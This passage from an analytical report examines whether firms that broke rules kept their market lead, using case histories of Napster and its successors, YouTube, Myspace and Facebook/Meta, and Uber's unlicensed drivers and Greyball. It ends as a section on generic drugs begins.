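None of these samples records whether a firm broke a law or skipped a safety step. Golder and Tellis collected 17 main facts about each category, including entry dates, owners and market shares, but none about compliance. Their 36 early leaders may include firms that cut corners, so the 53 percent that kept first place is the rate for all early leaders, not just law-abiding ones.

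Stern's device sample includes only firms that applied for approval and received it, so those firms can't be compared with ones that avoided the process or gave up along the way.

Answering the question directly would require a list of early leaders that records which rules each broke and which its rivals obeyed. Even then, with only 16 post-war early leaders to compare against, rule-breakers would have to do much better or much worse than 44 percent for the difference to stand out from chance.

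## Case histories: file sharing and social media

No such list exists, but the offence, the penalty and the later leaders are well documented in a few markets. Online music and social networks are useful cases because each changed leaders more than once within about ten years.

### Napster and its infringing successors

Shawn Fanning, a college student, released Napster in June 1999. The free program let people copy music files from each other's computers, while the company's servers kept an index of who had which song. Nobody paid the owners of the music. Eighteen record companies sued that December.

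In *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*, the trial judge, Marilyn Patel (2000), found that Napster planned to attract a huge audience first and earn money from it later. One internal estimate put growth at more than 200 percent a month without any marketing, and another document forecast 75 million users by the end of 2000. One of the company's planning papers recommended "wooing the industry before we try to undermine it". The record companies' statistician sampled 1,150 downloads and found that 87 percent belonged to copyright holders.

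According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*, Napster argued in its defence that people used it to sample music before buying, to reach songs they already owned, and to copy music with its owners' permission. Judge Patel thought these uses trivial. Napster had promoted unknown artists only after the lawsuit made that convenient, and those artists accounted for 14 files in the sample.

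Despite the lawsuit, the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad paid $13 million for a fifth of Napster in May 2000, implying a value of $65 million for a company with no revenue. The firm was betting that Napster would keep much of its audience whatever the courts decided.

In July 2000 Judge Patel ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the plaintiffs' music, but an appeals court suspended the order two days later. In February 2001 the appeals court ruled that Napster was probably liable (Beezer, *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, 2001). It narrowed the order so that record companies first had to tell Napster which songs to block. It left most of Patel's findings in place (Rosini, *Summary of the Ninth Circuit's Decision*, 2001).

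Napster's audience peaked that month at about 26 million people, according to the research firm Jupiter Media Metrix. The forecast of 75 million probably counted everyone who had ever signed up. From March the company tried to filter out the listed songs, but the filter missed many. Napster went offline in July 2001, and Patel barred it from reopening until the filter worked completely, which never happened. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. The software company Roxio bought its name and technology for about $5 million, less than a tenth of the value that Hummer Winblad's purchase had implied.

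Most of Napster's users did not turn to legal music. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people copied 2.8 billion files through Napster in February 2001, and about 3 billion through four other file-sharing systems that August. One of the four was FastTrack, the network behind Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus. Napster's central index had given the company knowledge of the copying and the power to stop it. FastTrack's designers put the index on users' computers instead. StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, drafted advertisements asking Napster's users what they would do when the courts shut Napster down.

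The new design worked for about four years. Federal courts cleared Grokster and StreamCast in 2003 and 2004 because neither could control what people did with the software. Kazaa's founders sold it in 2002 to Sharman Networks, a company run from Australia and registered in Vanuatu, which made it harder to sue. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a company is liable if it promotes its product as a tool for infringement. Grokster closed within five months. Sharman agreed in 2006 to pay the music and film industries more than $100 million and to filter Kazaa.

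Some of the people behind these companies did much better than the companies. Kazaa's founders, Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, reused its peer-to-peer approach in the internet telephone service Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion. Napster's backers fared worse. The German media group Bertelsmann lent Napster tens of millions of dollars, hoping to turn it into a legal service. Music companies sued Bertelsmann for keeping Napster alive, and by 2007 it had paid them about $300 million.

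### The licensed services that followed

In December 2001, soon after Napster closed, the big record companies started two legal subscription services, Pressplay and MusicNet, but few people signed up. Neither offered music from all the big companies at first, and downloads stopped working when a customer stopped paying. Obeying the law was not enough to win customers from Kazaa, which was free and offered more songs.

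Apple became a legally compliant successor to Napster and Kazaa. It opened its iTunes Store in April 2003 with 200,000 songs, licensed by all five big record companies and priced at 99 cents each. Customers could keep the songs and move them to an iPod, Apple's portable player. They bought a million songs in the first week, and by 2008 Apple sold more music than any other American retailer.

But Apple also benefited from the copying. It earned most of its money from iPods, which could play illegally copied files as easily as bought ones. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, estimated in 2007 that songs from the store made up less than 3 percent of the music on the average iPod. Much of the rest came from people's own CDs, but file sharing must have helped sell iPods.

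Spotify, a Swedish company, launched in 2008. Like Napster, it offered nearly any song immediately, but it did so with licences. It paid for those licences partly by giving the big record companies shares in its business. However, the book *Spotify Teardown* (2019) reports that an early test version played files that Spotify had no right to use. By the end of 2024 Spotify had 263 million paying subscribers, and that year it made its first annual profit.

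Lyons (2024), in *Generative AI's Napster Moment*, adds that licence fees can keep new companies out of a market. Apple could use its music store to sell hardware, and Spotify could draw on investors for years, but a small firm with neither advantage would have struggled to follow them. Record companies' American sales fell by about half, from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2010, although economists disagree about how much of the fall file sharing caused.

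### Why YouTube survived

YouTube opened in 2005 and let anyone post a video. Many people posted television clips and music videos they did not own. Google's own video site screened uploads more strictly and had a much smaller audience. In October 2006 Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in shares, holding back an eighth of them for a year as security against legal claims. In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued for at least $1 billion.

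YouTube had a better legal defence than Napster. A 1998 American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, contains a "safe harbour" for companies that store material for their users. Such a company owes no damages for users' infringements if it does not know about the particular copies and removes them promptly when the owner complains. Napster had invoked the same law, but it stored no music, and it went offline before a trial could decide whether the law protected it. A judge ruled for YouTube in Viacom's lawsuit in 2010. An appeals court revived part of the case in 2012, the judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

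Google also gave copyright owners a reason to tolerate the copies. In 2007 YouTube introduced a system, later known as Content ID, that compares each upload with files the owners supply. An owner can block a matching video or leave it up and collect a share of the advertising revenue. YouTube also signed licences with big music companies, starting a few weeks before its sale to Google. Napster had sought licences only after the record companies sued, and most of them preferred to shut it down.

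The video site Veoh relied on the same safe harbour as YouTube, but without Google's money. Universal Music sued it in 2007. Veoh won in 2009, but it had spent so much on the case that it went bankrupt in February 2010, almost two years before an appeals court upheld its victory. Veoh was also smaller than YouTube and may have failed anyway, but its founder blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

It is harder to say whether infringing clips gave YouTube its lead in the first place. YouTube beat Google's stricter site, which suggests that the clips helped. But YouTube was also easier to use, and its videos could be played on other websites, including Myspace pages.

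### Myspace and early Facebook

SixDegrees, the first mover in social networking, opened in 1997 and closed in 2001. Friendster followed in 2002 and Myspace in 2003, and Myspace became the early leader. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought it in 2005 for $580 million. By 2006 Myspace was the most visited website in the United States, with about 100 million users, according to *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019).

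Myspace let anyone join and showed each profile to everyone by default. Newspapers and television blamed this openness for sexual assaults on teenagers who had met strangers on the site. This lack of safeguards broke no law. When the family of a girl who had been assaulted sued, the courts dismissed the case because American law shields websites from liability for what their users post. In January 2008 Myspace promised 49 state attorneys general that it would do more to protect minors.

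Facebook started in 2004 with stricter rules. Members needed a university email address, and by default only classmates and friends could see a profile. In its first privacy policy, about 950 words long, the company wrote that they "do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer. A company whose code runs on many sites can use them to follow people from one site to another.

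Dina Srinivasan, who had worked in digital advertising, argues that these promises won the market for Facebook. Every network was free, so they competed on quality, including privacy. In surveys from the time, early Facebook users ranked privacy policy above terrorism as a concern and preferred Facebook's settings to those of Myspace. Once Facebook was ahead, network effects protected it from rivals.

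Srinivasan then compares what Facebook did before and after its rivals disappeared. In November 2007, with nearly 50 million accounts, it launched Beacon, which collected information about what members bought or read on other websites and published it to their friends. A Facebook executive told *The New York Times* that the company received no information about people who declined to share. Within hours, a security researcher showed that it did receive this information, and Facebook soon confirmed it. More than 50,000 people signed a petition, one of the first partners withdrew, and Facebook apologised and later closed Beacon.

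In 2009 Facebook promised members a vote on future changes to its privacy policy. The next year it began to supply other websites with "Like" buttons, whose code could track visitors, and assured the public that it would not use them that way. It later abolished the vote. In 2014, when Google was closing its rival network Orkut, Facebook started using the buttons to collect data for advertising. Srinivasan concludes that Facebook respected privacy only while people had alternatives. The company's profit margin rose from about 30 percent in 2010 to 47 percent by the time Srinivasan wrote.

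The evidence that privacy drew people to Facebook is weaker than the evidence that the company broke its promises. Srinivasan concedes that Facebook's design, its use of real names and its launch in colleges also attracted users. *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*, a BloombergQuint column, called Srinivasan's history selective but not inaccurate. *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (Digitopoly, 2019) was written by an early Facebook user who had not read the company's statements as promises.

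The timing also counts against the argument. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Its privacy protections were strictest before then, when it was still far smaller than Myspace, and it had about 12 million users that year. Nearly all of its growth came after it dropped the university requirement. Srinivasan says that Facebook overtook Myspace in the United States by mid-2007, but the article cited for this appeared in June 2008 and concerns visitors worldwide. Elsewhere Srinivasan gives Myspace twice as many users as Facebook in late 2007. If that is right, Facebook overtook Myspace after the Beacon scandal, which evidently did not deter many people.

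Another possible explanation for the retreat over Beacon is that people noticed what it was doing. It announced their purchases to their friends, sometimes spoiling a surprise present. The later tracking was invisible, which may be why people didn't object to it.

Other accounts of Myspace's fall concern the product and its owner. Sean Parker, who co-founded Napster and became Facebook's first president, credits Facebook's launch strategy and steady product improvements. Myspace had signed a $900 million advertising deal with Google that depended on traffic, and it crowded its pages with advertisements to meet the targets. In 2007 Facebook let outside programmers build games and other applications for it, months before Myspace did the same. The researcher danah boyd, who was interviewing American teenagers at the time, found that college-bound teenagers tended to move to Facebook, which had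 begun at Harvard, while many others stayed on Myspace.

These explanations are compatible, and the fear of strangers on Myspace probably contributed. Myspace lost its lead because its users left, not because a regulator or court took it away. In 2011 News Corp sold the site for about $35 million, 6 percent of what it had paid.

### Facebook after it won

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, first acted against Facebook in November 2011. It charged that the company had told users they could keep information private and had then repeatedly made that information public. Facebook agreed to get consent before sharing more than a user's settings allowed, and to undergo outside privacy audits for 20 years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first offence of this kind.

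Facebook then broke its 2011 settlement with the FTC. A researcher used a quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app, and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for this and other violations, by far the agency's largest privacy penalty, and required it to set up a privacy committee on its board.

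In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, accusing it of protecting a monopoly by buying the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, which had renamed itself Meta in 2021. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the ruling depended on whether Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, not when it bought the two apps.

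Boasberg found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube because its apps have become much like theirs. Americans spend only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends. Most of the rest goes to videos and other posts that software recommends. In a market that includes TikTok and YouTube, Meta has about 30 percent of users' time. Without YouTube, its share is 42 or 54 percent, depending on the data. If the lower figure is right, YouTube alone has nearly 29 percent, and Meta's lead over it is very small. But Boasberg acknowledged that time spent exaggerates the importance of video sites.

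The 2011 and 2025 figures in this table come from the District Court, and those for 2004 to 2007 from Srinivasan.

| Date | Event | Facebook's size |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | First privacy policy | 1 million users (Myspace had 5 million) |
| 2006 | Opens to the general public | 12 million users (Myspace had 100 million) |
| November 2007 | Beacon | Nearly 50 million accounts |
| November 2011 | First FTC settlement, no fine | Almost 850 million monthly users |
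| July 2019 | $5 billion FTC penalty | About 2.4 billion monthly users |
| November 2025 | Meta wins the monopoly case | More than 3 billion monthly users |

In 2026 Meta lost or settled a series of cases over harm to minors. In March a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for failing to protect children from predators on its platforms (Claims Journal, 2026). The next day, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed.

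The largest settlement came on 26 August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. State attorneys general had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks. Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions at least $12.1 billion over ten years (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026), and another $5 billion if other big platforms adopt similar protections. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta denied all wrongdoing (Scientific American, 2026).

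The terms also change the product. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 am, which only a parent can lift. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. The strictest limits would therefore apply to Meta and its competitors at the same time. Without that condition, Meta would have risked losing teenagers' time to TikTok. The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

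A different New Mexico case produced the biggest penalty. In September a jury found that Meta had misled people about privacy, including who could see their data, and counted more than 43 million violations. State law allows up to $5,000 for each. The judge calculated that more than $219 billion was warranted but reduced it to $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion and said it would appeal. The cases over minors also continue. At the end of October Meta settled with a teenager during a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the August agreement leaves thousands of suits by individuals and school districts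 in progress.

Even if Meta pays all of these sums in full, they and the FTC's 2019 penalty total about $49 billion. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times valued the company at nearly $2 trillion and expected the New Mexico ruling to have little effect on it. The penalties would therefore equal about 2.5 percent of Meta's value. This is only a rough guide to the kept fraction, because the share price already reflects some of the expected penalties, and much of Meta's value would exist even if it had obeyed every rule. The limits on teenagers could also cost Meta more than the fines, because teenagers may form habits on other platforms.

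### Violation, product or funding

Each firm that cut a corner had one of the four outcomes set out at the start of the report, although for some firms the outcome depends on the date considered.

| Firm | Corner it cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | Helped people copy music without licences | Other rule-breakers displaced it in 2001 |
| Kazaa and Grokster | The same, without a central index | Closed or filtered by 2006; licensed services later led the market |
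| YouTube | Hosted clips that users had no right to post | Kept its lead |
| Myspace | Let strangers see and contact young users | A firm with stricter rules displaced it by 2009, after relaxing some of them |
| Facebook | Broke privacy promises; accused of harming minors | Has kept its lead so far, though TikTok and YouTube are close |

Napster and Grokster failed because their main services depended on copyright infringement. Both had large audiences when courts ruled against them. YouTube could remove infringing clips and still have millions of home-made videos, and Facebook could pay its fines and keep operating. A firm seems much more likely to survive a penalty if it can stop breaking the rule without losing what attracts its customers.

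The product seems to have mattered most in the contest between Myspace and Facebook, though the two differed in so many ways at once that it is hard to be sure. The product also explains why Apple succeeded where Pressplay and MusicNet failed, since all three had licences.

Funding helped YouTube outlast a lawsuit of the kind that ruined Veoh, but it did not rescue companies with other problems. Napster had Bertelsmann's money but could not persuade the other record companies to license their music. Myspace and Orkut declined even though they belonged to News Corp and Google. AOL bought the social network Bebo for $850 million in 2008 and announced two years later that it would sell or close the site.

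Who was harmed probably mattered too, as Kang's point about private lawsuits suggests. The record companies had the money to sue at once, and Napster was offline 25 months after its launch as a result. Each Facebook member lost too little privacy to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and the agency that was supposed to protect them could not fine the company for a first violation. By the time the states won a multibillion-dollar settlement, Facebook had been open to the public for 20 years and could afford to pay.

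## Case history: ride-hailing

Record companies could sue Napster themselves, but stopping unlicensed taxis was mostly a job for public officials. In San Francisco, Uber began with licensed cars. Two smaller companies were the first to use unlicensed drivers, and Uber copied them after regulators failed to stop them. This order of events differs from the usual story, in which Uber ignored the taxi laws, became too big to ban and left its law-abiding competitors behind.

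### Who broke the rule first

Uber opened in San Francisco in June 2010 as UberCab, with an app for summoning limousines. Its drivers already held licences from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates limousines, while cities regulate taxis. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2017) reconstructs what followed from documents and 27 interviews. In October 2010 the city and the state both ordered UberCab to stop. The city objected that the name made it a taxi company, and the state objected that the company had no permit of its own, although its drivers did. UberCab dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating, and Flores and Rayle found no sign that the state tried to enforce its order.

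Uber was never scrupulous, but it was more careful than the companies that followed it. Its vehicles had commercial licences, and a ride cost about 50 percent more than a taxi.

Some companies had offered booking apps while following all the taxi rules. According to Flores Dewey and Rayle (2016), in *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco*, the taxi company Luxor Cab introduced one in 2008 and a competitor did so in 2009. Neither app became popular, partly because each covered so few taxis. The city's limit on the number of taxis had also created a shortage that an app following the rules could not fix. A 2001 study had found that someone who telephoned for a taxi had only a 40 percent chance of getting a ride.

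In February 2012 Sidecar began testing a service that let ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars, and Lyft followed in May. Their executives had read the regulations, consulted the regulators and concluded that no existing licence would allow the business. The companies relied instead on an exemption for carpools, which covered work-related trips that were incidental to the driver's own journey and not mainly for profit. To qualify, they asked passengers for "donations" instead of fares.

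Lyft co-founder John Zimmer later said on a podcast that the company's legal analysis had led it to believe it was operating legally, according to Business Insider's *The cofounder of Lyft reveals the closest his $11 billion startup came*. San Francisco's taxi regulator, Christiane Hayashi, remembered Zimmer admitting that the service was not really ridesharing.

Uber first asked the state to shut its new rivals down. When the state didn't, Uber added a cheaper option, UberX, in July 2012. Flores and Rayle treat this as the moment Uber joined its rivals, but UberX seems to have started with licensed drivers in hybrid cars. In April 2013, The Next Web's *Uber stands up to resistant ridesharing regulators* still described UberX drivers as more or less professional. The fuller 2016 account suggests that Uber prepared to admit unlicensed drivers in California only after the state settled with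 all three companies in January 2013.

Before that settlement, in August 2012, the state's enforcement division ordered Sidecar and Lyft to stop, and threatened them with fines of up to $5,000 or three months in jail for every day they continued. Both ignored the order. In November the division issued a $20,000 citation to each of the three companies. It then suspended the orders and cancelled the fines in return for insurance and background checks.

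Elected and appointed officials had overruled enforcement staff. Mayor Ed Lee, who wanted technology companies in the city, kept its taxi regulators from acting and urged the state to write new rules. Michael Peevey, the president of the state commission, took the matter away from its enforcement chief. Taxi owners could do little to stop this. San Francisco did not let them sell their permits, so they had less money at stake, and less to spend on politics, than owners in other cities.

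### The policy paper of April 2013

On 12 April 2013 Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, published a policy paper explaining the company's change of course. Uber (2013) complained that Sidecar and Lyft used drivers without commercial licences or insurance, and said it had stayed out of this business for more than a year because drivers risked fines or criminal charges. Uber's own drivers had to buy a car and commercial insurance and spend thousands of dollars on licences. Sidecar and Lyft drivers avoided most of these costs, so the two companies could recruit faster and charge far less.

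Uber thought Sidecar and Lyft were betting that Uber, as the market leader and already under scrutiny, would be too cautious to follow them, and that regulators would not act before the new services had won enough public support. Uber judged that both bets were paying off. Regulators in Austin and Philadelphia had enforced the law, but those in New York, Seattle, Chicago, Boston and California had not. In Uber's view, the result was "one-sided competition", which it had stayed out of "to its own disadvantage".

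The company then announced a rule for deciding where to use unlicensed drivers:

- If a competitor operated for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat that as "tacit approval" and enter.
- If officials enforced the law clearly and consistently within those 30 days, Uber would stay out.

Wherever the law was unclear, Uber promised at least $1 million of insurance per incident and stricter background checks than local regulators required for commercial drivers.

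Non-enforcement lowered the chance of a penalty, which Uber could estimate by watching what happened to its competitors. It also put Uber at a greater disadvantage if it obeyed the law, because the competitors were using their lower costs to take drivers and passengers. Kalanick told an interviewer, quoted by The Next Web, that a rival with an advantage in recruiting drivers was "a problem". If officials had stopped Sidecar and Lyft promptly, both of Uber's reasons for breaking the rule would have been much weaker.

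Waiting 30 days also let Uber avoid most of the legal risk. Sidecar and Lyft would find out whether a city enforced its laws, and Uber could follow with more money and a better-known brand.

The paper was also public relations, so it is not a neutral account of Uber's motives. Uber wrote that it could have used regulation to thwart its competitors but had chosen to compete, yet ten months earlier it had asked the state to shut them down. Kalanick had also said in July 2012 that Uber would be happy to enter the market if regulators did not act. Uber was probably more worried about penalties than committed to the law. That makes the case more useful for judging incentives, because enforcement can restrain a company that fears penalties.

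Uber soon broke its own rule. In 2014 it started using unlicensed drivers in Austin and Philadelphia, the two cities it had named as enforcing the law. By then California had legalised the service, Uber had far more money, and Lyft was expanding too. In 2013 a city could keep Uber out for a while by enforcing its rules, but a year later a fine or the seizure of a few cars no longer deterred it.

### Legalisation and the end of Sidecar

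California legalised ride-hailing in September 2013. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) created a new legal category for companies that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. Each company needed a permit, but its drivers did not. The companies had to train drivers, check their criminal records, and carry $1 million of insurance per incident. The decision did not limit the number of drivers or control fares.

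Uber had argued that it was a software company outside the commission's authority. The commissioners rejected this because Uber collected the fare and kept a share of it. They praised Lyft as the only company to acknowledge that the industry needed some overarching rules. Lyft had broken the licensing rule before Uber did, so a firm can break one rule early and still be fairly cooperative about the next.

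The new rules left a gap in insurance coverage. On New Year's Eve 2013 an UberX driver who was logged in to the app but had no passenger hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. Uber's insurance met the state's requirements but did not cover the accident. In September 2014 the legislature extended the insurance requirement to any driver with the app open. Uber also withheld data that the rules required it to report, and the commission fined it $7.3 million in July 2015. By then 22 states had adopted laws or regulations similar to California's.

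These rules applied to every company, so Sidecar had the same legal right to operate as Uber. But Uber had much more money. Flores Dewey and Rayle put the totals raised by mid-2015 at $6.9 billion for Uber, $1 billion for Lyft and $35 million for Sidecar. Uber had raised $11 million in early 2011, while the 2010 orders were still formally in force. Sidecar raised $10 million in October 2012, two months after the state told it to stop, so investors evidently did not expect the state to close these businesses. In August 2013, weeks after the state published its draft rules, Uber raised $258 million, according to *Timeline of Uber*.

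Sidecar had turned to deliveries by early 2015 and announced its closure that December, as Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *After Losing the Ride-Hailing Race, Sidecar Shuts Down*. General Motors bought most of Sidecar's remaining assets for less than the $39 million Sidecar had raised, according to a source cited by Fortune (2016). General Motors also invested $500 million in Lyft.

Sunil Paul, Sidecar's chief executive, blamed the company's failure on Uber's "practically limitless capital" and its willingness to do anything to win (GeekWire). Paul had an obvious interest in blaming Uber, and Lyft survived the same competitor, but Lyft had raised almost 30 times as much money as Sidecar. Both Lyft and Sidecar took the early legal risk, and Sidecar, which had little money, gained almost nothing from it.

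### Greyball and the other scandals of 2017

In March 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber, whose defiance had looked mostly open, had also been deceiving officials for years with a tool called Greyball.

When Uber entered a city where its service was illegal or disputed, inspectors tried to order rides so they could fine the drivers or seize their cars. Uber's staff tried to identify these inspectors by watching for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app near government offices, checking whether a payment card belonged to a police credit union, and searching social media. Once they had tagged an account, the app showed its owner cars that did not exist, or none at all, and a driver who accepted the owner's request by mistake could get a call to cancel the ride. An inquiry by the city of Portland, Oregon, found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts and denied 29 ride requests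 from inspectors in December 2014.

Greyball directly lowered Uber's chance of being penalized. It also makes Uber's 2013 rule look worse, because a company that hides from inspectors cannot treat a lack of enforcement as approval. Uber said the tool had other uses, such as protecting drivers from threatening customers, and promised to stop using it against regulators.

Uber had several other scandals in 2017. In January people accused it of undermining a taxi drivers' strike against President Trump's travel ban, and a campaign to delete the app spread. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described sexual harassment that managers had ignored, and Google's sister company Waymo sued it over driverless-car trade secrets. Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June. In November Uber admitted that it had concealed the theft of data on 57 million users and drivers.

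The market share figures below cover only ride-hailing apps, not taxis. Backlinko compiled them in *Uber Statistics*, largely from spending data collected by the research firm Second Measure.

| Date | Uber's share of US ride-hailing |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | 91% |
| July 2016 | 84% |
| January 2017 | 82% |
| July 2017 | 75% |
| January 2018 | 71% |
| January 2021 | 68% |
| May 2023 | 75% |
| March 2024 | 76% |

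Uber lost 11 percentage points of market share during 2017. It had already been losing about three points every six months, so it would have lost about six if that trend had continued. The scandals might therefore account for roughly five points. This estimate could be too high, because Lyft was expanding into many new cities that year and had new funding for discounts.

The campaign to delete Uber's app was a political boycott, and passengers may have cared more about it, or about sexual harassment at the company, than about Greyball. So Uber's lost market share is weak evidence of how customers punish a company for evading the law. Nearly all of that share went to Lyft, which had used unlicensed drivers before Uber did.

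Lyft's share peaked at 33 percent in March 2021 and fell to 24 percent three years later (Backlinko). Bloomberg Second Measure changed its sample of consumers in July 2022 and warns against comparing its recent figures with those from before the change (*Uber vs. Lyft*). Part of Uber's apparent recovery may come from the new sample, but most of it is probably real. Uber's American sales passed their pre-pandemic level in April 2022, while Lyft's were still below theirs in March 2024. Uber also reported its first annual operating profit for 2023. But Lyft (2026) reported a record 262 million rides in the second quarter of 2026, including rides on the European taxi app Freenow.

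Uber has therefore kept its lead in the United States. Its kept fraction there is high, and might be above 1 because the rule it broke no longer exists.

### Where Uber was banned or sold out

Outside the United States, Uber gave up several markets, some because officials enforced the law and others because a local rival was winning.

| Place | What happened to Uber | Rival that gained | Was the rival more compliant? |
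|---|---|---|---|
| China | Sold to Didi, 2016 | Didi | No, it also used unlicensed private cars |
| Southeast Asia | Sold to Grab, 2018 | Grab | Not by much; it began with taxis but added private cars before several countries allowed them |
| Russia | Agreed to merge with Yandex.Taxi, 2017 | Yandex.Taxi | Somewhat; it began by sending orders to licensed taxi firms |
| South Korea | Ended UberX after prosecution, 2015 | Kakao | Yes, it sent passengers licensed taxis |
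| Hungary | Left after a new law against it, 2016 | Taxify, now Bolt | Yes, it used licensed taxis |

In the places where Uber sold its business, money mattered more than the law. Kalanick said in early 2016 that Uber was losing more than $1 billion a year in China, where Didi was also spending heavily. China announced national rules legalising ride-hailing that July, and Uber agreed to sell four days later. It received a 17.7 percent economic interest in Didi, worth about $6 billion at the combined company's reported value. Losing China therefore hurt Uber's owners much less than losing the American market would have.

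In July 2021 Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later they fined the company about $1.2 billion for mishandling data. The app returned in January 2023, and Didi was still the largest ride-hailing company in China.

In South Korea, prosecutors charged Kalanick in December 2014, and Uber ended UberX the following March. That same month Kakao launched a taxi-booking service that soon dominated the market. Kakao would have been a strong competitor anyway, because nearly every Korean with a smartphone already used its messaging app, but the ban meant that it did not have to compete with cheaper unlicensed drivers. Hungary's law had a similar effect for Taxify.

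Several European countries stopped Uber's unlicensed service without driving the company out for good. In France, Uber closed the service in 2015 and kept operating with licensed private-hire drivers. In Spain, it left at the end of 2014 and returned in 2016 with licensed cars. Cabify, a Spanish company that already used licensed cars, was able to grow in the meantime. Unlike Napster, Uber could obey the law and still offer most of what attracted its users.

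London used the threat of closure to change Uber's behaviour. The city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, partly because of how the company had handled criminal complaints and used Greyball. Uber kept operating while it appealed, changed its management and reporting, and won a 15-month licence the next year. The authority refused again in 2019 after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts. Uber again kept operating while it appealed, and it won in 2020.

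Compliant companies took over where officials enforced the licensing rule early and against everyone, while the companies with the most money won where officials did not. This fits what happened in San Francisco, but these are only a few countries, and they differ in much besides enforcement.

### Should regulators have closed Uber?

In June 2017 Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, argued in *Harvard Business Review* that regulators should shut Uber down. His article, *Uber Can't Be Fixed*, traced the company's scandals to its business model. He wrote that Uber's main advantage over taxis was using ordinary cars without commercial licences or insurance, so its staff learned that the company succeeded by breaking rules. He thought replacing Kalanick would not change that. Edelman acknowledged that Lyft had used such cars first, and argued that tolerating such conduct forces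 honest companies to copy it or lose. The 2013 policy paper is good evidence for that last point.

Edelman cited Napster as a precedent for closing Uber because Napster's closure made room for legal services such as iTunes. But most of Napster's users first moved to other infringing networks, and if regulators had closed only Uber, Lyft would have been the obvious beneficiary. By 2017 most states had also legalised ride-hailing, so closing Uber then would have punished it for breaking rules those states had since dropped.

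The main argument against closure is how much passengers gained. Cohen, Hahn, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, measured how much more people would have paid for UberX than they did. Uber multiplies its fares when demand is high, and at the time of the study it rounded the multiplier. Passengers in almost identical conditions could therefore see noticeably different prices, and comparing how many ordered a ride at each price shows how much price matters to them. The researchers estimated from nearly 50 million observations that American passengers gained $6.8 billion in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar they spent.

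The method is sound, but two of the five researchers worked for Uber. The estimate also assumes that nothing else changes. If Uber had closed, Lyft and others would have replaced much of its service, so passengers would have lost less than $6.8 billion.

It also counts only passengers. Taxi trips in San Francisco fell from about 2.5 million a month in 2012 to 870,000 in 2014, and many taxi drivers there had waited more than ten years for a permit. *Just a better taxi?*, a survey of 380 ride-hailing users in 2014, found that at least half of their trips replaced something other than a taxi, including public transport and driving, which could mean more traffic or less. Studies of road deaths disagree. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi found that deaths rose by about 3 percent after ride-hailing arrived in a city, while Anderson and Davis found that it reduced deaths, mainly by giving drunk people another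 way home.

The benefits to passengers are a good argument for changing the taxi laws, but they justify breaking those laws only if legal reform would otherwise have failed or taken much longer. That is plausible in San Francisco, where the permit system had survived two lawsuits and five ballot initiatives between 1979 and 1996, and later reforms had added few taxis. But the difficulty of reform does not justify Greyball, which prevented officials from finding out what Uber was doing, or the insurance gap that the 2013 accident exposed.

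## Case histories: pharmaceuticals

A drug company in the United States needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, whereas Uber could start carrying passengers and argue with officials afterwards. Drug companies that cut corners there mostly did so to get approval sooner, or in what they told doctors once a drug was approved.

### Why generic drug makers race

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic maker has not had to repeat the brand company's trials on patients. Instead, it files an abbreviated application showing that it can manufacture the drug properly and that its version is bioequivalent, meaning that about the same amount reaches the bloodstream at about the same speed. Pharmacists treat approved copies as interchangeable, so generic makers compete almost entirely on price and timing.

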